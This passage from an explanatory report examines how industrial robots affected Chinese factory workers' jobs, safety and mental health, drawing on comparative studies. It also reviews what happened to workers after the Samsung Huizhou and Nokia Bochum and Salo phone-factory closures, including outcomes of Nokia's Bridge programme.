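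The shortage was widespread. About 93 percent of the firms had trouble recruiting, and nearly 90 percent were short of workers. One human resources manager, who had just spent a month recruiting in north-eastern China, said that attendance at the city's annual job fair had halved in 2015 and again in 2016. But the air-conditioner factory that Xu and Ye studied had an age limit, which it had to relax to fill vacancies. This suggests that older applicants are usually at a disadvantage.

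Demand may also have protected these firms better than it protected phone assemblers. About 86 percent of the firms sold mainly within China, where consumer spending rose from $2.9 trillion in 2010 to $7.3 trillion in 2018. Large contract manufacturers depend much more on exports. *China's migrant workers worried by dwindling jobs, low pay*, by the journalist He Huifeng, describes a much gloomier mood in Guangdong during the trade war with the first Trump administration, when factories were downsizing, cutting overtime and moving abroad.

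Only 23 percent of the workers, about 560 people, made electronics or electrical goods, a category that can include air conditioners as well as phones. They were at least as worried as clothing and textile workers, and possibly slightly more, but the difference was too small to be sure of. The typical respondent was 34 years old and had a local hukou, whereas most phone assemblers are young migrants. If the argument about exit options is right, phone assemblers would have been even less worried than the people in the survey.

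A government bureau distributed the questionnaires for the researchers. This brought in answers from firms that would otherwise have refused, but the researchers could not control every part of the selection. If managers chose which four workers took part, they may have picked contented ones. Wu and Sun argue that if the bureau had tried to influence the results, it would have had an interest in exaggerating the harm from automation.

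Xu Yi attended meetings between labour bureaus, unions and companies in 2018 and 2019 in four of the cities that Wu and Sun surveyed. The bureaus welcomed automation as long as it caused no large collective disputes, and some local governments were proud of how many fewer workers factories needed because of it. Workers who knew that a government office was collecting the answers may have been careful about criticising a policy the government promoted.

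Workers can approve of new technology and still fear it. According to Huang, almost three-quarters of production workers at car suppliers in the Pearl River Delta said in 2017 that it was rational for their companies to automate. A worker could agree because a company that fell behind its competitors might close. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* makes a similar point about Chinese enthusiasm for AI, arguing that optimism and fear can look the same from outside among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s.

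### Can the survey and the city estimates both be right?

Both findings can be true because they describe different people. Suppose an assembler quits in March, expecting to find another factory job in April, and doesn't find one. No employer dismissed this person and no factory employs them, so Wu and Sun could not have surveyed them. In the data that Giuntella and colleagues used, the same person counts as a loss of employment. In the invented city, the researcher who found no layoffs and an economist who found a tenth fewer jobs would both be correct.

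Attrition and survivorship bias could therefore explain the whole gap, even if every worker answered truthfully. We don't know whether they do, because no one has followed the workers who left these factories. The city estimates also cover all of China from 2010 to 2016, whereas the workers in Guangdong described the two years before the survey, in a province where labour was especially scarce.

Age probably explains part of the gap too. Employment fell most among people aged 45 to 59 in the exposed cities, and the average person in that study was seven years older than the average worker in Wu and Sun's survey. Factories that could not find enough 25-year-olds may have had little interest in hiring 50-year-olds.

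People who keep their jobs may also do badly over a longer period than the two years the survey covered. SOAS's *How automation is reshaping social mobility in China* reports that workers in jobs that machines could take over face declining economic prospects, and that holding such a job now predicts their economic future better than their family background does. The finding covers clerical work as well as factories, so it doesn't contradict what the Guangdong workers said about safety and effort.

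The survey is also dated. Huang puts robot sales in China at 140,500 in 2019, about two-fifths of the number installed in 2025. The Star's *Rise of the machines in China* (2025) still used the survey to address what would happen to more than 100 million manufacturing workers, though it noted that the interviews predated the pandemic. When one of the two researchers surveyed Guangdong companies again in 2023, 71.6 percent of the manufacturers reported a labour shortage, compared with nearly 90 percent earlier, although the two samples may not be comparable. In August 2026, AP's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026) described people in many kinds of work, including physical tasks, who had lost their jobs to AI or feared that they would.

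## Injuries and mental strain among workers exposed to robots

Just over half of the workers in Wu and Sun's survey who had experienced automation said it had made their jobs safer, and most research on injuries supports this view. The evidence on mental health is more limited, but it suggests slightly more strain among Chinese factory workers and much more among people in American areas that gained many robots. Most of the Chinese health data come from people who still had jobs, so they provide little information about the health of workers who left.

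### Illness and stress in two Chinese surveys

In *Pain or Anxiety?*, Liu, Luo and Seamans (2023) studied only manufacturing workers, using one survey for physical health and another for mental health. In the China Health and Nutrition Survey, people in 52 prefectures reported whether they had been ill or injured in the past four weeks, in six rounds between 2000 and 2015. In the China Family Panel Studies, with data from 2010 to 2016, people reported symptoms of depression in the past week. Giuntella and colleagues used the same household survey for their job estimates. The researchers estimated each prefecture's robot exposure with the same formula as Giuntella and colleagues.

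Their estimate for illness or injury is −6.393, which is the change in the chance of reporting one for each extra unit of exposure. A whole unit appears to mean one robot per worker, far more than any prefecture had. To get a realistic figure, they multiplied the estimate by the standard deviation of exposure in the sample, 0.00116, or about 1.2 robots per thousand workers:

| Reported in the past four weeks | Average | Calculation | Change |
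|---|---|---|---|
| Illness or injury | 9.56% | −6.393 × 0.00116 | −0.74 percentage points |
| Cough | 6.76% | −8.704 × 0.00116 | −1.01 points |
| Muscle pain | 2.35% | −3.221 × 0.00116 | −0.37 points |
| Rash | 0.48% | −1.354 × 0.00116 | −0.16 points |

Out of 1,000 workers, about 88 would report an illness or injury instead of 96. Coughing fell more than illness and injury overall, so much of the result may concern coughs and colds rather than accidents.

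Muscle pain is the complaint closest to assembly work, but its apparent fall is the least reliable of the four. When the researchers used robot adoption in Japan as an instrumental variable, the estimated fall in illness or injury more than doubled, but they no longer found a fall in muscle pain. The gains were clear only among workers under 42 and those with no more than a high-school education. Average exposure to robots in this survey was also about a ninth of that in the survey on stress, so the results describe a much less automated China.

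Stress rose slightly with exposure to robots. The researchers averaged each person's answers into a score from 1 to 5, where a higher score means worse mental health. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation (0.00416 in this sample) raised the score by 10.904 × 0.00416, or 0.045 points. That is about as much as if four or five workers in every 100 had answered every question one step worse. The estimate is statistically significant only at the loosest conventional level.

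Among workers aged 42 and over, the score rose by 0.080 points, and this estimate is much firmer. Among younger workers it rose by 0.033 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A larger rise among older workers makes sense because older people also lost the most jobs in exposed cities, but the gap between the age groups could be due to chance.

The paper also reports that stress rose mainly among less educated workers. This is harder to judge because the estimate for better-educated workers is based on only 274 observations and is extremely imprecise.

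### Accidents and deaths at work

Wei Luo, Lixin Tang, Yaxin Yang and Xianqiang Zou summarised a much more dramatic result for VoxChina in February 2026. They used city governments' statistical bulletins for 2013 to 2019 to compare workplace accidents and deaths in cities whose industries gained many robots with those in cities whose industries gained few. An accident counted if it caused a severe injury, a death or a loss of more than 1 million yuan, according to VoxDev's *How robots have improved worker safety in China* (2025).

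One more robot per thousand workers reduced accidents by about 0.25 a year per thousand residents and deaths by about 0.035. The researchers then calculated how much of the national improvement robots could explain:

| Per thousand residents | 2013 | 2019 | Share of the fall attributed to robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 0.218 | 0.040 | about two-thirds |
| Deaths | 0.0446 | 0.0218 | just over 70% |

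Chinese officials have reasons to under-report accidents, so the researchers checked the result in two other ways. In the China Health and Nutrition Survey, one standard deviation more exposure to robots cut the chance of injury by 2.25 percentage points between 2009 and 2015. People in exposed cities also made fewer searches on Baidu, China's main search engine, for terms such as "workplace injury certification".

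All three sources show a fall, but the size of the effect on deaths is hard to believe. If the cities are typical of China, which has 1.4 billion people, robots were preventing about 23,000 deaths a year by 2019. The country had added about 629,000 robots since 2013, which works out to one death prevented each year for every 28 robots. At that rate, the 60 robot arms in Everwin's polishing workshop in Dongguan would have prevented two deaths a year among a few hundred polishers.

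Robots are also rare in mining and construction, which are dangerous industries. The result held when the researchers left out cities with many miners, but cities that gained robots may also have inspected factories more strictly or closed unsafe workshops. Robots probably reduced accidents, but by less than these figures imply.

It is also unclear which age group benefited most. Luo and colleagues found the largest reductions in injuries among older workers, whereas Liu, Luo and Seamans found clear gains only among younger ones. Both teams used the same health survey, but they covered different years and occupations. Luo and colleagues measured injuries and work-related illness, while Liu, Luo and Seamans counted any illness.

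### Chinese studies that found harm

Yuan and Wang (2026), in *Industrial robots and worker health in China*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They used the household panel survey from 2010 to 2022, so their data include years when China had far more robots. Among manufacturing workers, one standard deviation more exposure had these effects:

- The share who said their health was no worse than a year earlier fell by 2.1 points, from an average of 81.1 percent.
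- The share with a chronic disease that a doctor had diagnosed rose by 0.5 points, from an average of 6.6 percent.
- Mental health worsened by 0.0047 points on a scale from 1 to 4, which is too little to matter in practice.

They then analysed the question about illness or injury that Liu, Luo and Seamans had used, and found more illness among manufacturing workers where there were more robots. The results could differ because the papers cover different years or define manufacturing workers differently, but there are also reasons to doubt the newer paper. The table with this result contains a positive estimate with a negative test statistic, which is impossible. The average person in the full sample was also over 51, much older than most electronics workers.

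Other Chinese studies found that robots improved workers' health. One, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Robots and Health* (2025), found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the probability of chronic disease by 8.67 percent. *Technological progress and labour welfare* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used a labour survey covering 2014 to 2018 and found that robots substantially improved workers' health.

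The disagreement may come partly from when injuries were measured. *Robot application and occupational injuries* (2022) used data on cities in Guangdong and found that injuries rose in the first two years after robots arrived, then showed no clear increase. New machines bring unfamiliar hazards, and few Dongguan firms trained their operators, so many of the city's subsidised projects would have put workers through a riskier period before any benefit appeared.

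Robots also injure people directly, though severe cases are rare. Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot-related accidents in American severe-injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, and the typical injuries were finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso.

### The United States, Germany and Norway

In *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) used American injury records from about 80,000 workplaces a year between 2005 and 2011. An increase of one standard deviation in robot exposure, or 1.34 robots per thousand workers, meant 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, from an average of 7.1. In manufacturing, the fall was 1.75 from an average of 6.3. These rates are based on hours worked, so they would not fall simply because a factory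 employed fewer people.

Injuries serious enough to keep people off work did not measurably fall. This is another reason for caution about the Chinese estimate for deaths, although American factories were safer to begin with. Electronics had the largest weight in the American calculation, as in China, but the result held when the researchers removed electronics plants.

Mental health got worse in the same American areas. Deaths from drugs and alcohol rose by 10.5 percent, and adults reported about half a day more of poor mental health a month, compared with an average of 3.7 days. Suicides did not measurably change. These figures cover everyone, including people who had lost jobs and those people's families, whereas Liu, Luo and Seamans measured stress only among manufacturing workers. This could help explain why the American results look so much worse.

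Gihleb and colleagues followed 6,228 people in Germany between 1994 and 2016. A one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure reduced the risk of disability by about 5 percent relative to the average, and the chance of having a very physically demanding job by 4 percent. They found no harm to mental health, and suggest this is because robots caused no wave of layoffs there. But they assessed mental health in Germany using satisfaction with work and life and how stressful each occupation usually is, which could easily miss depression or anxiety. They also cite another team that found a decline in mental health using similar German data.

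*Sick of Robots* (2025), a Norwegian study, comes closest to the experience of workers who remain in an automating factory. Umblijs and Østbakken matched firms' robot imports with doctors' records of sick leave, so they knew which firms had bought robots without estimating exposure from a city's industries. They compared workers at those firms with workers at firms that bought their first robots at least five years later. Everyone in the main analysis stayed at the same firm from three years before the robots arrived to four years after.

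Sick leave rose by 1.7 days a year, or 14 percent. Among workers with routine tasks it rose by almost five days, and about half of that increase came from muscle and joint complaints. Time off for injuries clearly rose only among engineers and technicians, a group that includes the people who maintain the robots. The overall increase in sick leave was 1.3 days at firms that automated after 2008, compared with 2.7 at firms that automated earlier, which may mean that newer robots are easier to work with.

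Norwegians receive full pay for up to a year of sick leave, so they can stay at home with a sore shoulder. A Dongguan assembler who depends on overtime would be more likely to keep working. Small repeated movements like those in phone assembly cause this kind of strain, but Chinese accident data would not include it.

Umblijs and Østbakken found no clear rise in psychological sick leave among workers who stayed. They also cite Chinese research that links robot exposure to heavier drinking and an American study that links automation to suicide. Gihleb and colleagues did not find a connection with suicide.

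Research on American warehouses also suggests that a fall in one kind of injury can be misleading. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports fewer severe injuries where robots did the heavy lifting and long walks, but describes the overall result as a reshuffling of risk. It counts sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems as non-severe injuries.

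*Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, published by the robot industry's trade body, IFR, reports that growing robot use in European industries between 2011 and 2019 was associated with a fall of about 4.3 percent in death rates and 3.2 percent in injury rates. Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies*, which appears to describe the same research, says the gains depended on industries that invested in skills and on strong protection for workers. Phone assembly plants make a high-tech product, but with their high turnover they hardly meet those conditions.

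### Which explanations researchers have tested

The best-tested explanation for the fall in injuries is that robots removed dangerous tasks. Gihleb and colleagues found that the share of Americans in very physically demanding occupations fell by 6.3 percent when exposure to robots rose by one standard deviation. In China, Luo and colleagues found that nearly all of the fall in injuries came from safer conditions within occupations, rather than from workers moving to safer occupations or fewer people working. Lower employment accounted for 1 percent of the effect on accidents and 1.7 percent of the effect on deaths.

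Work can become safer on average within an occupation without anyone's own job becoming safer, because survey occupations are very broad. Suppose one category contains 20 polishers, who each have a 10 percent chance of injury in a year, and 80 inspectors, who each have a 2 percent chance. The average is 3.6 percent. If robots replace the polishers and the factory lets them go, the average falls to 2 percent, and a calculation like this one would count most of the improvement as safer conditions. The robots did remove a dangerous job, but the inspectors face the same risk as before.

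Liu, Luo and Seamans did not measure fear of job loss, the usual explanation for the rise in stress. The contrast between the American and German results is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Wu and Sun measured fear of automation but did not connect it to health.

Longer hours could also strain workers, and Giuntella and colleagues found that people worked longer in Chinese cities with more robots. Liu, Luo and Seamans adjusted for hours worked, so their estimate leaves out any stress that longer hours caused. A Chinese paper, *机器人应用与劳动健康* ("Robot application and worker health"), found instead that robots shortened working hours and improved mental and physical health. Researchers have not settled whether hours rose or whether they affected health.

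The evidence for a faster pace of work comes mainly from interviews and shop-floor accounts that researchers collected in Guangdong. Umblijs and Østbakken suggest that faster or more repetitive work explains the Norwegian muscle complaints, but they had no data on the pace of work.

Yuan and Wang tested the broader idea that robots weaken workers' bargaining position. They found that higher pay brought smaller health benefits in cities with more robots. The statistical support for this is weak, and the test does not show how workers' conditions changed.

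### Workers missing from the health data

Companies and officials say that robots spare workers harm, and the evidence supports this for jobs such as welding and polishing. For workers who fit cables and screens, the Norwegian evidence suggests that automation could make strain worse. These findings do not show whether robots were good for workers' health overall, because people who lose their jobs usually drop out of the data.

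Departures alone could make workers appear healthier. Suppose that 96 of 1,000 factory workers report an illness or injury, about the average in the survey that Liu, Luo and Seamans used. If 60 of the workers then lose their jobs to robots, and 13 of those 60 were ill or injured, 83 of the remaining 940 are ill or injured. The rate falls from 9.6 percent to 8.8 percent, slightly more than the estimated benefit, although nobody's health has improved. This happens if the workers who leave are a little more than twice as likely to be ill or injured as the average worker.

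We don't know whether that happened in China. In Norway, workers with a history of sick leave were less likely to leave after robots arrived, which made the workers at automated firms look less healthy. But Norwegian law protects people from being dismissed for illness, and a Chinese factory that shrinks through resignations may lose its weakest workers first. The city figures on accidents and deaths avoid this problem because they count accidents among all residents, whether or not they have a job. But they record only accidents, so they would miss depression or heavy drinking after a layoff.

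Some research from outside China has looked at workers who left their jobs. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* cites a 2026 study by Di Giacomo and Lerch, who found that some workers displaced after robots arrived later received disability benefits. It also cites evidence that robots reduced how many people quit for health reasons. Applications for disability benefits can therefore fall overall even while some displaced workers start to need them.

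## Phone factories that closed: Samsung in Huizhou and Nokia's help for laid-off staff

No known study has followed electronics workers who lost their jobs to robots, but researchers in Finland have followed thousands of people who left Nokia as its phone business collapsed. Three years later, a quarter of those without a degree were unemployed, even though Nokia paid generous severance and ran a widely praised support programme. Samsung also offered help when it stopped making phones in the Chinese city of Huizhou in 2019, but what happened to most of the workers is not publicly known.

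Samsung moved production to cheaper countries, and Nokia both moved production and lost customers to the iPhone and Android. Robots caused neither closure, but the cases are relevant because companies that close factories make much the same promises as companies that automate them. Relocation and automation are also easy to confuse when all an observer can see is a shrinking workforce.

### Samsung leaves Huizhou

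Samsung opened the Huizhou factory in 1992, and in 2017 the plant made about 17 percent of the company's smartphones, according to Caixin Global's *Local Firms Pick Up Laid Off Workers From Samsung Plant in China* (2019). About 4,000 people worked there in early 2019. The South China Morning Post found a notice at the gate, dated 28 February, that the factory had stopped hiring.

In early June, Samsung offered workers voluntary redundancy. They had until 14 June to accept, and the severance pay was better than Chinese law required, according to KrASIA's *Samsung begins layoffs in its last factory in China*. About 700 people left on these terms that month, and Samsung invited other employers to recruit them. In October, the company confirmed that it had stopped making phones in China. Sixth Tone's *Samsung Moves Mobile Phone Production Out of China* reports that Samsung promised subsidies,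 help finding work and chances to transfer, and that the factory's social media account had advertised job fairs since June.

The help probably made a difference to some people, but the 700 were fewer than one in five workers. They also had to decide before Samsung confirmed that the factory would close. Anyone who saw the February notice and left in the spring would have missed the offer. Samsung could not have transferred anyone to the same work in another Chinese city, because it no longer assembled phones anywhere in the country.

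Caixin Global attributed Samsung's departure to rising costs and stiffer competition. The company had held almost 20 percent of the Chinese smartphone market in mid-2013, but its position was weak by 2019, so it had less reason to make phones there. The South China Morning Post attributed the move to Vietnam and India largely to the trade war between China and the United States. According to *Samsung Stops Production of Phones in China* (Shilov, 2019), the company shipped equipment from its Chinese factories to plants abroad. People in other countries then did the work. Giuntella and colleagues checked electronics cities separately because relocation like this could otherwise look like an effect of robots.

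The closure also hurt people who had never worked for Samsung. Li Bing, who ran a restaurant near the factory, told the South China Morning Post that it used to take in 60,000 to 70,000 yuan a month but now took in only a few hundred yuan a day, from two or three tables. If a few hundred means 300, sales had fallen to about a seventh of what they were. The customers had been migrant workers living nearby, so the drop suggests that many of them had left the area.

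### Bochum, where the workers asked for more automation

Nokia had 50 percent of the world market for mobile phones at the end of 2007. In January 2008 it announced that it would close its factory in Bochum, in western Germany, cut 2,300 jobs, and move the work to Romania and Hungary, where wages were lower. Soon afterwards it announced a record profit for 2007, according to Deutsche Welle's *Closure Deal* (2008), and Germans were outraged.

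The works council, the elected body that represents employees in German companies, tried to save the plant. According to Nokia (2008), the council proposed more automation and a change in what the site did in February, but managers decided that the alternatives were not feasible. The council presumably asked for automation because it preferred losing some jobs to losing the whole factory.

Nokia agreed to pay for a $316 million plan to help the workers, according to RCR Wireless' *Nokia pays big to close German plant* (2008). That is about $137,000 for each of the 2,300 jobs. Nokia also set up a transfer company, a temporary employer that would offer the workers jobs for up to a year after the factory closed. The state government demanded back more than $90 million in subsidies, saying Nokia had broken a promise to create a minimum number of permanent jobs.

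The plan left some people out. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, reported in *Social plan for redundant workers agreed at Nokia plant in Bochum* (2008) that the plan covered around 2,000 employees. Its database of job losses lists another 2,000 temporary agency jobs on top of the 2,300 that Nokia announced. If the agency workers got nothing from the plan, almost half of the jobs were lost without compensation.

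Money did not guarantee new work either. In February 2009, seven months after the closure date, Germany applied for EU funds to help more than 1,300 of the dismissed workers find jobs, according to the European Commission's *1,300 Duitse arbeiders in mobiele telefoon-industrie (NOKIA) ontvangen hulp*. They made up more than half of the permanent staff, though the financial crisis had made jobs scarce by then.

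The jobs did not last in Romania. In December 2011 the Romanian government applied to the same EU fund because Nokia had dismissed 1,904 people there.

### What the Bridge programme offered

Nokia's board approved a different approach to layoffs in early 2011, partly because of the anger over Bochum. The company was about to cut thousands of jobs in Finland and elsewhere, and it created a programme called Bridge for employees at the affected sites. Esko Aho, a former Finnish prime minister who was then a Nokia executive, said the programme would support "quick re-employment" and that the staff had skills in high demand (Nokia, 2011).

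Barrios-Fernández, Harju and colleagues (2024), in *The Aftermath of a Superstar Firm Collapse*, describe five routes, and employees could choose any of them:

- **Another post at Nokia.** The company helped people apply for its own vacancies.
- **A job elsewhere.** Nokia paid for career coaching and organised job fairs.
- **A new business.** Founders could get €10,000 to €25,000 each, for up to four founders per firm. They had to submit a business plan and work full-time in the firm for at least a year. Nokia took no share of the company.
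- **Training.** This included vocational courses in the factories.
- **A plan of their own.** An employee could propose something else, such as work for a charity.

The grants were probably a small part of what Nokia spent on departing staff. About 550 people started firms through Bridge in Finland, so even if each had received the maximum grant, the total would have been less than €14 million. Severance cost far more. Finnish staff who left voluntarily before layoff negotiations ended typically got 6 to 18 months' salary, depending on their length of service. The workers who left earned about €53,000 a year on average, so six months' pay was roughly €26,500, more than the largest grant. Nokia had paid such severance before Bridge existed.

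Terms could also get worse while workers were still deciding. At the Salo factory in south-west Finland, Nokia cut the maximum payout from 15 months' pay to 12, and 50 employees walked out mid-shift, according to Evertiq's *Workers leave Nokia plant in the middle of a shift*.

Nokia reported that almost 18,000 people took part in its Bridge program worldwide, including 5,000 in Finland, that they founded about 1,000 companies, and that 60 percent had found their next step by the day they left. The company benefited too. Future Skills Centre's *Nokia's bridge program*, a summary of a business-school case, reports that a third of phone sales in 2011 and 2012 came from new products that staff developed and made at sites due to close or shrink. In BBC's *The upside to being let go by Nokia*, a former employee recalled that people who knew they would be laid off in six months could keep working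 with their Nokia laptop and email address.

The 60 percent figure may well be accurate, but it doesn't show whether Bridge worked. A next step could be a training course, and a job that began on the day someone left Nokia might have ended a month later. The figure also leaves out pay. Above all, many engineers would have found work without any help, so the figure could have been 60 percent even if the programme had no effect.

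### Where Nokia's Finnish staff were later

Finland keeps registers that link every resident to an employer and an income, and Nokia let researchers identify its units in them. This allowed Ali-Yrkkö, Kuosmanen and Pajarinen (2022), in *Structural change in the ICT sector*, to trace 21,330 people who left between 2009 and 2014. The table gives the share who had a job or worked for themselves:

| Position at Nokia | After one year | After two years | After three years | In 2017 |
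|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior staff | 70.7% | 73.2% | 72.9% | 81.1% |
| Everyone else | 47.1% | 58.5% | 60.6% | 70.8% |
| All leavers | 61.8% | 67.6% | 68.3% | about 77% |

"Everyone else" combines clerical and factory staff. Among otherwise similar people, clerical staff were 17 percentage points more likely to have a job after a year than the remaining workers, most of whom were presumably from the factories. So the share of factory workers with a job after a year was probably closer to 40 percent than 47.

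The totals also make the outcomes for laid-off staff look somewhat better than they were. More than 4,000 Finnish employees moved to Microsoft when it bought Nokia's phone business in 2014. The researchers counted them as people who had left Nokia, though many had kept their jobs under the new owner. If all of them were working a year later, removing them would cut the overall rate from 62 percent to about 53 percent.

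Three years after leaving, workers aged 55 to 59 were 49 percentage points less likely to have a job than comparable workers under 30, and those aged 50 to 54 were 26 points less likely. Of all the workers whom other companies hired, about two-thirds worked in services and fewer than one in ten in electronics manufacturing.

These figures don't include the workers' pay or show what would have happened if they had lost their jobs at another company. Barrios-Fernández and colleagues studied both by comparing about 11,800 people who left Nokia during seven rounds of layoffs between 2009 and 2012, before the Microsoft sale, with people who left 269 other Finnish firms at about the same time. The people they matched lived in the same county and were similar in age, sex, education, field and length of service.

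Three years later, the former Nokia workers were five percentage points more likely to be unemployed than the matched group. Among those without a degree, 25 percent were unemployed and another 12 percent were outside the labour force, compared with 15 and 6 percent of graduates. Before the layoffs, Nokia workers had incomes of about €53,000 a year, compared with €49,000 for the matched group. Five years afterwards the two groups had similar incomes, so the Nokia workers had lost more. These incomes include benefits, which in Finland replaced roughly 60 to 70 percent of a worker's wage for up to 500 days of unemployment, so wages alone probably fell further.

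The cause of the gap is unclear. Severance pay could have let people take longer to find a job, but it doesn't seem to be the explanation, because the extra unemployment was concentrated among less educated workers, who could least afford to wait. The gap also remained when the researchers compared people in similar occupations, so it wasn't just due to a glut of phone engineers.

### Did Bridge help?

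Some Nokia workers left before Bridge began, so Barrios-Fernández and colleagues could test the programme by comparing them with those who left after it started. They measured how much worse each group did than matched workers. If Bridge had helped, this gap should have been smaller for the people who left after it started, but it did not narrow for unemployment or income, among either graduates or other workers. Nokia paid severance in both periods, so the comparison tests only Bridge.

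This is the best test of a company's welfare programme in the electronics industry, but it is not conclusive. The comparison included everyone who left after Bridge began, whether or not they had used it, so the average would understate any benefit to participants. Bridge could also have made looking for work less frightening without changing the outcome.

Bridge probably led more graduates to start businesses. Before it existed, graduates leaving Nokia were 3.5 percentage points more likely to start one than similar people leaving other firms. Afterwards they were 5.4 points more likely, although the estimate of this increase is imprecise. Kang, Rannikko and Tornikoski analysed Nokia's own survey data in *How a laid-off employee becomes an entrepreneur* and found that some kinds of start-up support worked for both research staff and others. But the firms that former Nokia workers founded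 were about 20 percent more likely than comparable new firms to close within eight years, and the survivors averaged about four employees, too few to replace a factory's jobs.

### Assembly workers in Salo

Of the factories in these studies, Salo most resembles a phone assembly plant in China. Nokia announced in June 2012 that it would close the factory, cutting about 850 jobs on top of 1,000 cuts earlier that year, according to the Taipei Times (2012). The newspaper also reported that the town would lose 90 percent of its tax revenue, but this is probably true only of taxes on companies, because Finnish towns also tax their residents' incomes.

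The best follow-up comes from the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which pays part of the cost of retraining and job-search help after mass layoffs. The European Commission's *Activities of the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund in 2013 and 2014* (2015) gives results for the first 1,000 people dismissed in Salo and for those dismissed in Romania, at the end of about two years of help:

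| | Salo | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 1,000 | 1,904 |
| Received help | 829 | 1,595 |
| Had a job or worked for themselves | 367 (44.3%) | 1,007 (63.1%) |
| Worked for themselves | 3 | 63 |
| In education or training | 104 | 0 |
| Unemployed or not looking for work | 358 | 588 |

Only three of the 829 people in Salo were self-employed, so start-up grants, the part of Bridge with the clearest effect, did almost nothing for this group. The share with jobs, 44.3 percent, is close to the 44.9 percent average across the 34 European cases in the same document, but it leaves out the 171 people who did not use the fund's help. Depending on how many of them found work, between 37 and 54 percent of all 1,000 had jobs.

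Romania's higher figure does not necessarily mean its workers did better. Salo's workers had better unemployment benefits while they studied or looked for a good job, and some Romanians may have had to take whatever job they could find. The European Commission acknowledges that the rates are a snapshot and do not show the type or quality of the jobs. It also reports that the rates tend to rise in the months after a programme ends.

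Three years after leaving Nokia, people who had worked in south-west Finland, Salo's region, were still about seven percentage points less likely to have a job than comparable people around Helsinki, according to Ali-Yrkkö and colleagues. The gap had shrunk to three points by 2017.

Nokia also stopped production at a large factory near Chennai, India, in 2014. India has no equivalent of the Finnish registers, so researchers cannot trace the assemblers there in the same way.

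### How wages, robots and tariffs decide where phones are made

Managers choose between robots and relocation by comparing costs, and each option changes the value of the other. Suppose that assembling a phone takes $12 of labour in coastal China and $6 in Vietnam. Robots halve the labour and cost $2 a phone in either country. Production in Vietnam adds $4, because many of the parts still have to come from China. The last column adds a $20 tariff that a customer's country charges on phones from China:

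| | Labour | Robots | Extra transport | Total | Total with tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, by hand | $12 | $0 | $0 | $12 | $32 |
| China, with robots | $6 | $2 | $0 | $8 | $28 |
| Vietnam, by hand | $6 | $0 | $4 | $10 | $10 |
| Vietnam, with robots | $3 | $2 | $4 | $9 | $9 |

If robots can't do the work, the company moves to Vietnam to save $2 a phone, and China loses all the jobs. If robots can do it, the cheapest choice is to automate in China, where half the jobs survive. This is roughly what the Bochum works council hoped for. With the tariff, the company moves even if robots can do the work, and it uses them in Vietnam, which gains only half as many jobs as China loses.

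Tariffs matter much more than wages in this example because they apply to the whole value of the phone, and labour is a small part of that. This is also why moving inland is only a partial answer. Foxconn's inland plants brought jobs closer to many migrants' home villages, but a phone made in Henan faces the same tariff as one made in Shenzhen.

Foxconn is now expanding abroad while upgrading its plants in China. Tu (2026) reports in *Foxconn shifts China manufacturing from expansion to upgrade* that the company expects its capital spending to rise by more than 30 percent in 2026. It is adding large-scale capacity in the United States, Mexico, India and Vietnam, partly to meet demand for AI servers. In China it is spending on new equipment and more precise production at existing plants. That will tend to reduce the number of assemblers in China, because without extra capacity there will be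 little new output to replace the jobs lost to better machines. Workers in China who lose their jobs may never learn whether automation or the expansion abroad was the cause.

### What a company would have to report

For the worker, the cause of a job loss matters less than what happens next. A company that says it looked after its people can show it in the same way in either case. It would count everyone whose work ended, including agency staff and people who resigned after a hiring freeze. It would report how many had jobs after one year and after three, because the Finnish figures changed considerably in between. It would also compare their new pay with their earlier pay, and their progress with that of similar people who lost jobs elsewhere.

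A job-placement rate doesn't account for lower pay. If 60 of 100 laid-off workers find jobs, a company can report a success rate of 60 percent. But if the new jobs pay 80 percent of the old wage on average, the 100 workers together earn only 48 percent of what they did before.

| Claim or study | Who was counted | After how long | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung in Huizhou: severance, job fairs, transfers | 700 early leavers out of about 4,000 | Not followed | Not reported |
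| Foxconn in Kunshan: staff moved to higher-value work | Remaining workers, number not given | Not stated | Not reported |
| Nokia in Bochum: compensation and a transfer company | About 2,000 employees, apparently not the 2,000 agency jobs | Not followed | Not reported |
| Nokia's Bridge: 60 percent had a next step | Programme participants | The day they left | Not reported |
| EU fund in Salo: 44 percent in work | 829 of 1,000 dismissed | About two years | Not reported |
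| Finnish registers, matched with other firms' leavers | All 11,800 people who left in seven layoff rounds | Three years for jobs, five for income | Total income, including benefits |

Only the last row comes close to meeting the test, and it comes from independent researchers rather than Nokia. Nokia deserves credit for letting them identify its factories in the data, since their results were less flattering than its own. The company also spent far more on laid-off staff than Samsung or Foxconn is known to have spent, and its programme gave them time and information that workers in Huizhou seem to have lacked.

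A company can do better than the first four rows without national registers. Samsung had the phone numbers of 4,000 people in Huizhou. If it had reached a random 400 a year later and asked whether they were working and what they earned, it could have estimated the share in work to within about five percentage points. People who had moved or were ashamed of being out of work might not have answered, so Samsung would also have had to publish how many it failed to reach.

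## Mexican export factories and robots in the United States

Samsung and Nokia closed factories to move phone production to countries with lower wages. That reason for moving disappears if a robot in Ohio can do the job more cheaply than a worker in Mexico, so robots in one country can cause job losses in another. The best evidence comes from Mexico. Economists agree that American robots held back Mexican exports but disagree about how many jobs were lost as a result.

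### How a robot in one country can cost a job in another

Many of Mexico's export factories are maquiladoras, which import parts duty-free, assemble them and export the finished goods, mostly to the United States. The Mexican government created the system in 1965. By 2002 maquiladoras provided 28 percent of the country's manufacturing jobs, up from 4 percent in 1980, according to *Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020).

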